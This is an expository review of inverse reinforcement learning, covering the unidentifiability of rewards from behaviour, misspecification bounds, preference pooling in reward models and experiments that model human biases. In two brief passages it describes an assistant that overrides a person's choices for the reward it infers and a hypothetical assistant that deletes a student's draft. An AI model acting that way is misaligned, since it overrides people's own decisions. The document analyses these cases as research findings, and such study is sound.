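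An assistant that acts on someone's behalf without knowing what they want can serve them very badly. Regret is the reward lost by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. For example, an assistant might have to bring someone either salad or cake, knowing only that one is worth 1 to them and the other −1. A wrong guess has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever dish the person wants, and no other method can guarantee a lower expected regret.

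### Salad tomorrow, cake today

A person orders salad for tomorrow's lunch but takes cake for today's. Most people would call the cake a lapse. A planner and a reward function can represent both choices. The reward function gives salad a value of 1 for its later benefit to health, and cake 0.6 for its immediate pleasure. The planner halves any benefit that is not immediate. For today's lunch, cake counts for 0.6 and salad for 0.5, so the person takes cake. For tomorrow's lunch, cake counts for 0.3 and salad still counts for 0.5, so the person orders salad.

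Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs that fit any policy, which they call degenerate. The table applies them to the two lunches and adds the lapse with both its signs reversed:

| Reading | Planner | Reward function | Best lunches for the person (today, tomorrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Halves every delayed benefit | Salad 1, cake 0.6 | Salad, salad |
| Indifferent planner | Makes these two choices whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Any |
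| Greedy planner | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Cake, salad |
| Greedy planner, signs reversed | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Salad, cake |
| Lapse, signs reversed | Does what the first planner would do if every reward had the opposite sign | Salad −1, cake −0.6 | Cake, cake |

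All five readings predict the same behaviour. If the person is indifferent, nothing matters to them. If they are greedy, as in the third row, they never make a mistake, and in the fourth row they make one every time. An assistant could justify any combination of lunches by choosing one of these readings.

### Why simplicity does not select the lapse

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and this preference often lets machine learning overcome similar impossibility results. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They argue that this measure does not favour the ordinary explanation of a person's behaviour.

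Suppose the shortest program for a person's entire policy is 1,000,000 bits long. If a planner and a reward function fit that policy, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, which might take 100 bits of extra code. The pair must therefore be at least 999,900 bits long, because otherwise the pair plus the extra code would be a shorter program for the policy.

The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. Each consists of the policy plus a little code, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 for doing this". If that code also takes 100 bits, a degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, and no pair that fits can be more than 200 bits shorter.

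The ordinary reading has to reproduce the same policy and also separate what the person wants from how they go wrong. In the lunch example, suppose salad is still worth 1, cake is worth c, and the planner multiplies delayed benefits by k. The person takes cake today if c is greater than k, and orders salad for tomorrow if c is less than 1. Both c = 0.6 with k = 0.5 and c = 0.9 with k = 0.1 fit these choices. By taking the cake, the person loses 0.4 in the first case but only 0.1 in the second. Further choices could narrow down these values, but only for an observer who had already assumed this kind of planner.

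A full account of a person would need many such numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. To describe this bias, a planner would have to specify how strong it is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Indian and American participants explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a problem after hearing an argument. An account of someone's errors would therefore contain information about the person who wrote it, and that information is not in the policy.

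Preferring simpler explanations also does little to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, and describing the reversed pair takes only a few more bits.

### Where the argument is informal

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the ordinary reading and every other reading takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable if short programs in it can express the operations in their proof, such as applying a planner to a reward function. How short these programs must be is a matter of intuition, and they note that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable in general.

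They also call a planner and reward function "reasonable" if the pair agrees with human judgements about rationality. They cannot define this formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the problem. Their claim that reasonable pairs are more complex than degenerate ones is therefore a conjecture, supported by the kinds of evidence above and by the failure of past attempts to find a simple way to separate goals from errors.

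This conjecture matters because a simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The formal result shows only that the degenerate readings are close to the shortest possible. In the example, the proof allows the ordinary reading to be up to 200 bits shorter than a degenerate one, which would make it overwhelmingly more probable, and only the conjecture rules this out.

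Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs remain simple even when the measure includes a program's running time. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not exclude the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy planner. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but probably not mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

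### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that cannot be deduced from behaviour. One such assumption is that people want what they choose in advance, when they are not tempted, so eating the cake is a lapse. Another is that people know best what they want at the moment of eating, so ordering the salad was a wrong prediction of what they would want the next day. The logistic choice rule is also a normative assumption, since it treats every departure from the best option as random. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because many human errors are systematic. They hope that a few weaker assumptions, combined with enough data, would suffice.

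People's judgements about one another are a possible source of the assumptions a learner needs. Friends of the person at lunch would probably agree that the cake was a lapse, although the theorem applies to them as much as to a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A learner could try to acquire these assumptions from examples of such judgements. Some experiments instead try to learn people's errors from tasks where their goals are known. However, the friends' agreement shows only that they make the same assumption. Where cultures or individuals disagree about what is rational, a developer still has to choose whose judgement to use.

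Asking the person does not avoid the problem. The statement "I wish I had taken the salad" is itself an action, and the indifferent planner can produce it just as it produces the choice of cake. To count the statement as evidence, the observer must assume that people's reports reflect what they want. That assumption is plausible in many cases, but people's assessments of their own values can change with something as minor as question order.

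Another possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

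If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could reveal whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour, but only if the reader knew what the variables stood for. Nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain, so interpreting them would require assumptions too.

An assistant that tries to maximise the right reward function for a person can still have an incentive to override their decisions. If it knows that the person wants salad but sometimes takes cake, it can get more reward by choosing for them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this incentive exists whenever the person is not fully rational and the assistant can change their behaviour. They point out that their framework does not yet include a concept of self-determination, so preventing such interference would require a further assumption about what people want.

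### Doubting that a fixed reward function exists

All of these replies assume that the person has a reward function for the observer to find, but there may not be one. Someone asked in the morning about lunch may care about health, and the same person at a colleague's birthday party may care about joining in. If neither attitude distorts the other, there is no fact about which one is the true preference. The same could be true of the preferences in the disease problem.

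In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on preferences. They say that preferences do not capture everything that matters in human values, and that people may hold values that cannot be compared on a single scale. They propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit each system's social role and that the people affected have agreed on.

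On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is less surprising, because behaviour cannot reveal a number that does not exist. But an assistant that orders lunch still has to choose something, and a standard such as "respect the user's considered wishes" requires a judgement about which wishes count as considered. The critique changes what a developer should look for, but a record of behaviour is still not enough to make the choice.

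### Models of behaviour that are almost right

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning still looks for a reward function and assumes that people act optimally or with some random error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. They consider it unrealistic to expect a perfectly specified model, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward function becomes misleading.

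Skalse and Abate gave their first answers in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They consider a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function which would produce the observed policy if the learner's assumption about the person were correct. The weaker of their two tests of success requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger test requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

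A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification on either test. One that assumes the logistic choice rule passes the weaker test as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. It passes the stronger test only if its sole error is the value of b, the number that measures how closely choices follow value. A wrong b scales all differences in value by the same factor, which leaves the ranking intact.

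Suppose that salad is worth 1 to someone, soup 0.5 and cake 0. If they choose salad 50% of the time, cake 30% and soup 20%, the logistic rule correctly identifies salad as the best option but wrongly ranks cake above soup. If temptation raises cake to 50% and lowers salad to 30%, the rule identifies cake as the best option. The rule can therefore identify the best option despite a bias only if that option remains the most common choice. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem with two money decisions, most people chose the worse pair, so the rule would fail to identify even the best option.

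These results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a small error about the environment or about how heavily a person discounts the future would make the inferred reward function only slightly wrong. Their later work shows that nothing guarantees this. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated.

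The discount factor sets how much a reward's value shrinks with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner has this factor wrong by any amount, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. The result holds for all the standard models of behaviour and every environment in which actions affect what happens.

A version of their three-state example shows why. A commuter can travel directly to the office, which is worth 1, or go by way of a shop, where both legs of the journey are worth 0. The commuter's discount factor is 0.90, and they go directly. A learner that assumes 0.91 could infer that the direct route is worth 1, the first leg of the detour 182 and the second leg −200:

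| Discount factor | Inferred value of the detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (assumed) | 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0 | Direct |
| 0.90 (true) | 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2 | Detour |

The inferred rewards explain the behaviour perfectly under the learner's assumption, but an assistant that used them with the commuter's real discount factor would choose the wrong route. A smaller error in the discount factor could lead to the same mistake if the rewards were larger and cancelled each other out.

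Errors about the environment have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move directly right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so they produce the same behaviour. On a grid where nobody slips, the first rewards a step to the right and the second penalises it.

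The rewards of 182 and −200 look contrived, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough for failure. Limiting the learner to plausible reward functions might exclude such pairs, as long as the true reward function is still allowed. The theorems show that accuracy has to come from something other than the standard assumptions, such as prior knowledge about what people's goals are like, but they do not show that a typical inference fails when the discount factor is off by 0.01.

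Skalse and Abate also find that small changes in observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. Someone who chooses salad 51% of the time appears to prefer it slightly, and a drop to 49% reverses the conclusion. Their measure of distance does not depend on the overall size of rewards, so this reversal counts as a complete error even though someone who is nearly indifferent would lose little from it.

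### People who are still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats a person's policy as fixed, but people change their behaviour as they find out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* of someone who samples various film genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommender system that treated the early choices as settled preferences would misjudge this person. The researchers examined what an observer can infer from the choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each film.

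The first model assumes only that the person eventually does well, meaning that their average regret per choice approaches zero as the number of choices grows. The person can use any method of learning. The observer can then find the best option by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these predictions is at most 1 more than the total loss from the person's own mistakes.

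The observer is only guaranteed to learn which option is best for the person. Someone who watches only thrillers from the first day has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to them and every other genre is worth 0, or if all genres are worth the same. The observer sees identical choices in both cases and cannot tell them apart, so in at least one of them its error about the other genres never shrinks. This matters if the service runs out of thrillers and has to recommend something else.

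The second model assumes that the person follows the logistic choice rule, using estimates of each option's value that improve over time. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and converts the shares into values by taking logarithms. Suppose someone first watches 30 films, ten from each of three genres, and then chooses thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%. With b = 1, the true difference in value between thrillers and comedies is log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25. After 100 films, the expected counts are 59 thrillers and 24 comedies, which gives an estimate of 0.90. After 1,000 films the estimate is 1.22, because the first 30 films make up a much smaller share of the record.

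Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general bound on this error. If the person's own estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The bound applies only after the person has tried every option, and it weakens when some options are rare. They extend it to problems in which each choice affects the next situation, and conjecture that similar guarantees hold for other measures of error.

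In this model, the observer learns what a person wants from their choices of inferior options, which inverse reinforcement learning often treats as a nuisance. If someone watches comedies fairly often and westerns rarely, the observer can tell which they would prefer if thrillers were unavailable. Someone who has learned to choose perfectly reveals only their favourite. But the result depends on the logistic rule being correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the model does not reflect the limits of human rationality, because the person's estimates must eventually become exact. Someone who takes cake every day and never learns to resist it would appear to value cake highly, however long the observer watched.

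### Pooling people who disagree

A reward model usually learns from many raters, so it can go wrong even if every rater chooses consistently and without error. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and fit a reward model with the logistic choice rule, B still receives the highest score.

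Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain such results by showing that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count. With comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, this count is the sum of the shares of raters who prefer a response to each of its rivals:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
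|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

This happens because training raises a response's score when the response wins more comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers it when the response wins fewer. Training stops when every response's predicted number of wins matches its observed number. Under the logistic rule, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

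In this example, B scores 0.31 points higher than A, and A scores 1.24 points higher than C. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. It also predicts that 82% prefer B to C, although all raters do. These errors cancel when B's two rates are added, and a model that gives each response a single score cannot remove them. Optimising for these scores then makes B more common than A, and best-of-N sampling never returns A when B is in the sample.

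The result also depends on which responses the developers compare and how often they compare each pair. If they leave out C, A scores 0.41 points above B, so the winner depends on whether they include a response that nobody ranks first. With all three responses included, A scores above B once more than half of all comparisons are between A and B.

Raters who understood this could influence the outcome. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0. A would then win with its unchanged count of 1.2.

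It is not obvious that B is the wrong winner. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Whether B or A is better for the group as a whole depends on how strongly people feel, and the comparisons do not record this. The following values both produce the rankings in the example:

| | Values for the 60% (A, B, C) | Values for the 40% (A, B, C) | Average value of A | Average value of B |
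|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority feels strongly | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Majority feels strongly | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

In the first case B is much better on average, and in the second A is. Comparing averages assumes that one unit of value is equally important for every rater. A developer has to decide separately whether to choose the majority's favourite, the response with the highest average value, or one that nobody strongly dislikes. Fitting one score per response means using the Borda count by default.

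Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for influences on a choice that the training data does not record. Like *Diverging Preferences*, their paper proposes learning a distribution of scores for each response. A developer can tell from a wide distribution that A divides opinion, but not which of the two rankings an assistant should follow.

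## Experiments with learners that model human error

Behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants, so a learner has to assume something about how people make mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A learner could treat the lateness as random error, attribute it to the planning fallacy, a known bias towards underestimating how long tasks take, or learn the pattern of the student's errors from earlier projects.

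Learners that treat errors as noise usually use the logistic choice rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that inferring rewards from expert drivers has helped to guide self-driving vehicles on unfamiliar roads. The rule also remains common in research. For example, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) generates robot demonstrations from simulated people who follow it. But the rule treats errors as random, with no consistent direction, so a learner that uses it cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

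Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. A learner that attributes the student's lateness to a weakness for immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### A preference that flips with time

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a well-studied bias into a learner. Hyperbolic discounting is a way of valuing delayed rewards:

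value = r/(1 + kt)

Here r is the reward, t is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. Suppose someone with k = 1 per day can have $100 on a certain day or $110 the day after:

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 | Either |
| 0 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

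A month ahead, the person plans to wait for the larger payment, but when the day comes, they take the smaller one. A value of k = 1 is extreme, but the person also switches with any k above 0.1. They would never switch under exponential discounting, where each day of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor.

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner that assumed human errors were random noise would infer from the daily smoking that the person values it.

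### A walk past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues tested their learner on a grid world, a small map on which an agent moves one square at a time. The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. An agent called Alice sets out on the shortest path to the cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Her route makes little sense if she simply prefers doughnuts, because the other branch is nearer to her starting point.

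Hyperbolic discounting can explain why Alice sets out for the cafe but stops for a doughnut on the way. Suppose that a doughnut is worth 50 to her and a meal at the cafe 120, with a discount rate of k = 1 per step. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is 4 steps away and the cafe is 8. The discounted value of the doughnut is 50/5 = 10 and that of the meal is 120/9 = 13.3, so she sets out for the cafe. Four steps later, the other doughnut shop is 1 step away and the cafe is 4. The discounted values are now 50/2 = 25 for the doughnut and 120/5 = 24 for the meal, so she gives in.

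Another agent, Beth, has the same tastes and bias as Alice but foresees the temptation. She walks 9 steps to the cafe by a route that avoids the shop. At the start, the cafe by this route is worth 120/10 = 12 to her. Evans and colleagues call agents like Alice "Naive" and agents like Beth "Sophisticated". They differ only in how they predict their own later choices. A Naive agent expects to keep weighing the options as it does now, while a Sophisticated agent knows that its weights will change as it moves.

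The learner receives only the route. It evaluates many combinations of restaurant values, beliefs about which places are open, discounting strength, type of agent and amount of random error. For each combination, it calculates how probable the observed route would be and multiplies this by the combination's prior probability. The result is a joint probability distribution over preferences, beliefs and biases.

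From Alice's route, the learner concludes that she either is Naive or chooses very erratically. If she is Naive, then with the numbers above, the meal must be worth more than 90 for her to set out towards the cafe and less than 125 for her to give in to the doughnut. Someone who did not discount at all would walk to the cafe for any value above 50, so the learner could infer less about how much they wanted the meal. Biased behaviour can therefore be more informative than perfect behaviour, provided the learner models the right bias.

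If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may also have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and settled for the cafe. The learner allows for both this explanation and the avoidance of temptation. In another test, it was shown an agent choosing doughnuts twice and the cafe once. It inferred a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, whereas a learner that did not model the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts.

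Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In one experiment, after seeing evidence that the agent liked the cafe, 120 people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of the detours. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing this evidence. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and a preference for a particular shop more often than temptation, and the learner's three most probable explanations for each route matched theirs.

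Fifty people judged the agent that visited the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, and 54% thought it preferred the cafe, close to the learner's 59%. Because 54% is only 27 people, opinion may have been evenly split, but many of them clearly did more than count visits. The comparison measures agreement with human intuition, and nobody could check that intuition because the agent was invented. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

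### Drivers who overlook the ice

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to attention. It models drivers who plan well but take only some objects into account. Before setting off, a driver settles on a simplified picture of the road. The driver tends to include an object if noticing it leads to a better plan, but each extra object takes mental effort, and habit can also favour or exclude certain kinds of object. For instance, someone used to driving in southern California may overlook ice.

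In their simplest test, a car crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 100 points. It loses 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and it may slip sideways on ice. The researchers simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, then applied inverse reinforcement learning to the resulting routes. They supplied the true rewards and let the method add a bonus for driving on ice. The best-fitting model still drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also mainly used one of two ice patches, while the original driver had crossed both about equally often. The original driver crossed ice because it failed to notice it, not because it liked it, and no reward for ice that the researchers tried could reproduce that.

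Their own method estimated the strength of the habits directly. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered habits concerning ice and cones well, but those concerning parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers take these cars into account even if they have some tendency to ignore them. The bias therefore seldom changes their behaviour, which makes it hard to detect. The method also requires the driver's rewards as input, whereas Evans and colleagues estimated biases and rewards together.

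### Learning the bias from examples

Shah and colleagues wanted a learner that would not need to know in advance which bias a person has. They simulated an optimal agent and five biased ones on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. The biased agents included the Naive and Sophisticated discounters. A myopic agent looked only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Each of the six agents also had a noisy version that followed the logistic choice rule.

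The learner represented the planner as a value iteration network, a type of neural network. Value iteration is a standard planning method that gives every square a value and repeatedly updates it from the values of the squares around it. The network does roughly this calculation with adjustable weights, so it can learn to reproduce a particular person's planning mistakes. Shah and colleagues learned the planner by holding the rewards fixed and adjusting the weights until the network's moves matched the agent's. They inferred the rewards by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the rewards.

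Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers had to make assumptions about the agent. They assumed in both versions of the experiment that it plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, the learner was also given the rewards for 7,000 grids. It learned the planner from these and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other version, it was given no rewards, but the researchers also assumed that the agent was close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and training then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

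Shah and colleagues scored each learner by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and counting how much of the maximum true reward this earned. Averaging their results for each group of six agents gives these percentages:

| Learner | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes logistic rule | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
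| Network, learns planner from known goals | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learns planner and goals together | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planning calculation, nothing learned | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner from known goals gained 22.5 points over assuming optimal choice and 9.8 points over assuming the logistic rule. All of the gain over optimal choice came from the noisy agents, even though five of the six agents without noise were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square still reveals that square's location.

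The networks also planned imperfectly. For agents without noise, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score to 95.8%, more than learning the bias did. The researchers concluded in 2019 that learning biases from data would become practical only with better planning networks, and that knowing about particular human biases remained useful until then.

Results in their appendix show how predicting a choice differs from inferring what someone wants. When the network did not start as an imitation of an optimal agent, the learner that trained the planner and rewards together predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves on new grids, more than any other learner. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact calculation predicted 25.7% of the moves, yet acting on its rewards earned 98.1%. Several moves are often equally good, so a learner can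 infer the right rewards and still fail to predict which move the agent will pick. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies, a learner can also predict the moves correctly from a planner and rewards that are both wrong.

### Skipping the planner

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) take a more direct approach in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They use examples of behaviour with known rewards to train a network to predict rewards from behaviour, without modelling how rewards lead to behaviour. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, their method scored close to the maximum for every type of agent and did at least as well as the planner learned from known goals.

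They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations consisted only of reaching towards the right place, as a person might point. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations directly made no progress.

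Consistent errors were easier to correct than random ones. If a demonstrator always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, a network can learn to reverse the reflection, but training cannot recover the information lost when a demonstrator moves at random.

The method needs a lot of information about goals. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 positions labelled with their true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the method closed only 2% of the distance in a version of the pick-up task with misleading demonstrations. New behaviour also has to come from the same source as the training examples, so a network trained on people who point at what they want could misread people who point at what they want removed.

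### How wrong the model of a person can be

Skalse and Abate showed that small errors in a model of a person can, in the worst case, cause large errors in what is inferred. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look for conditions that limit those inference errors. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a person's real choice probabilities and those the learner assumes.

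Their negative result concerns choices from a continuous range. Suppose a learner sees a single thermostat setting, 25 degrees, and infers that the person likes a warm room. The person actually prefers a cool room but has an odd fondness for settings within a thousandth of a degree of 25. The learner's model of the person is almost perfect because this fondness affects such a narrow range, but the one recorded choice falls inside that range. Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of recorded choices, and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a person within that limit whose goals the learner gets badly wrong. They consider this unlikely in practice because the person's quirks have to coincide exactly with the recorded choices.

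Their positive result is a bound on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. When the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against the reward that the learner is trying to infer, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least c, both for the real person and for the learner's model. If c = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Cutting the divergence to a quarter would halve the limit on the typical error to 0.1.

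In everyday terms, an action that becomes less appealing as a reward grows must not become more appealing as the reward grows further. If a better cafe makes someone less likely to buy a doughnut, an even better cafe must not make them more likely to buy one. Hong and colleagues found a counterexample to this natural-sounding condition on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

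The bound does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because they allow the reward function to take any form, while Hong and colleagues infer only a limited set of parameters, such as the reward for reaching a goal, and assume that the data identifies them uniquely. Their guarantees can also be weak. They derive a separate limit on the divergence between real and assumed behaviour when the learner has the discount factor slightly wrong. With five possible actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, that limit is about 11, so the two behaviours could have almost nothing in common. In their simulations, however, small errors about discounting or the risk of slipping led to small errors in the inferred reward.

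### What uncertain decisions reveal

Better data can help, as can better models. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, argue that uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify. Their example is an official deciding whether a traveller should go free. If the traveller certainly does not have a dangerous disease, every official would let them go, so the decision reveals nothing about how an official weighs public health against freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities may decide differently.

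The analysis covers decisions with two options, such as whether an emergency doctor treats a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient, 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack, and q the probability that the patient is having one. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

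The observer only has to find the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If the doctor treats patients with a 12% risk but not those with an 8% risk, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. If c is 0.10, missing one heart attack is as bad as treating nine healthy patients. If the tests were always conclusive, q would be 0 or 1 for every patient, and any value of c between 0 and 1 would lead to the same decisions.

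Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions the observer needs:

number of decisions ≥ log(2/δ)/(pε)

The estimate of c is then within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If p = 1, the observer can find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence from 74 decisions. If such cases are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738. If they never occur, no number of decisions is enough.

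The result extends to some doctors who make systematic mistakes. A doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate will sometimes send home a patient with an alarming heart trace. An observer that assumed the doctor had used the trace might conclude that the doctor cared little about missed heart attacks. If the observer knows what the doctor ignores, it can recalculate each patient's risk from the information the doctor uses and find c with the same number of decisions as before. An observer without this knowledge can still find c under a further technical condition, but may need many more decisions.

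These guarantees apply to a doctor who makes the best possible use of limited information, but not to one who misjudges probabilities. A doctor with c = 0.20 who thinks every risk is twice as high as it is will start treating at a true risk of 10%, and the observer will infer that c = 0.10. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not follow expected utility theory, and they leave alternatives such as prospect theory to later work. They also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities, which observers rarely do.

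### Simulated people and real ones

With simulated people, researchers can measure how well a learner infers goals, because they wrote the goals themselves. They can also generate thousands of demonstrations. But a simulated person errs only in the ways the programmer chose, usually just one or two. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that real behaviour combines all known flaws with others that nobody has modelled. Shah and colleagues add that people probably have different biases in different tasks, in which case a planner learned from one task could mislead the learner in another.

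Researchers can also give real people a goal and test whether a learner can infer it. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play would infer the wrong position. As the learner's model of the players became more accurate, the error in the inferred position shrank, with no sudden failures.

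This is encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten players together and treated it as the human, rather than using the players' flights directly as test data. They then improved the learner's model by mixing in more and more of this network, so every step brought the model closer to the right answer. By contrast, a psychologist who adds a bias to a model may make it more accurate in some situations and less accurate in others.

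More recent work still depends heavily on simulation. Schwarzer and colleagues used scripted demonstrators. Banerjee and colleagues took ten traffic scenes from recordings of real roads, but the driver whose biases they estimated was a trained program. They call tests on human behaviour an important next step.

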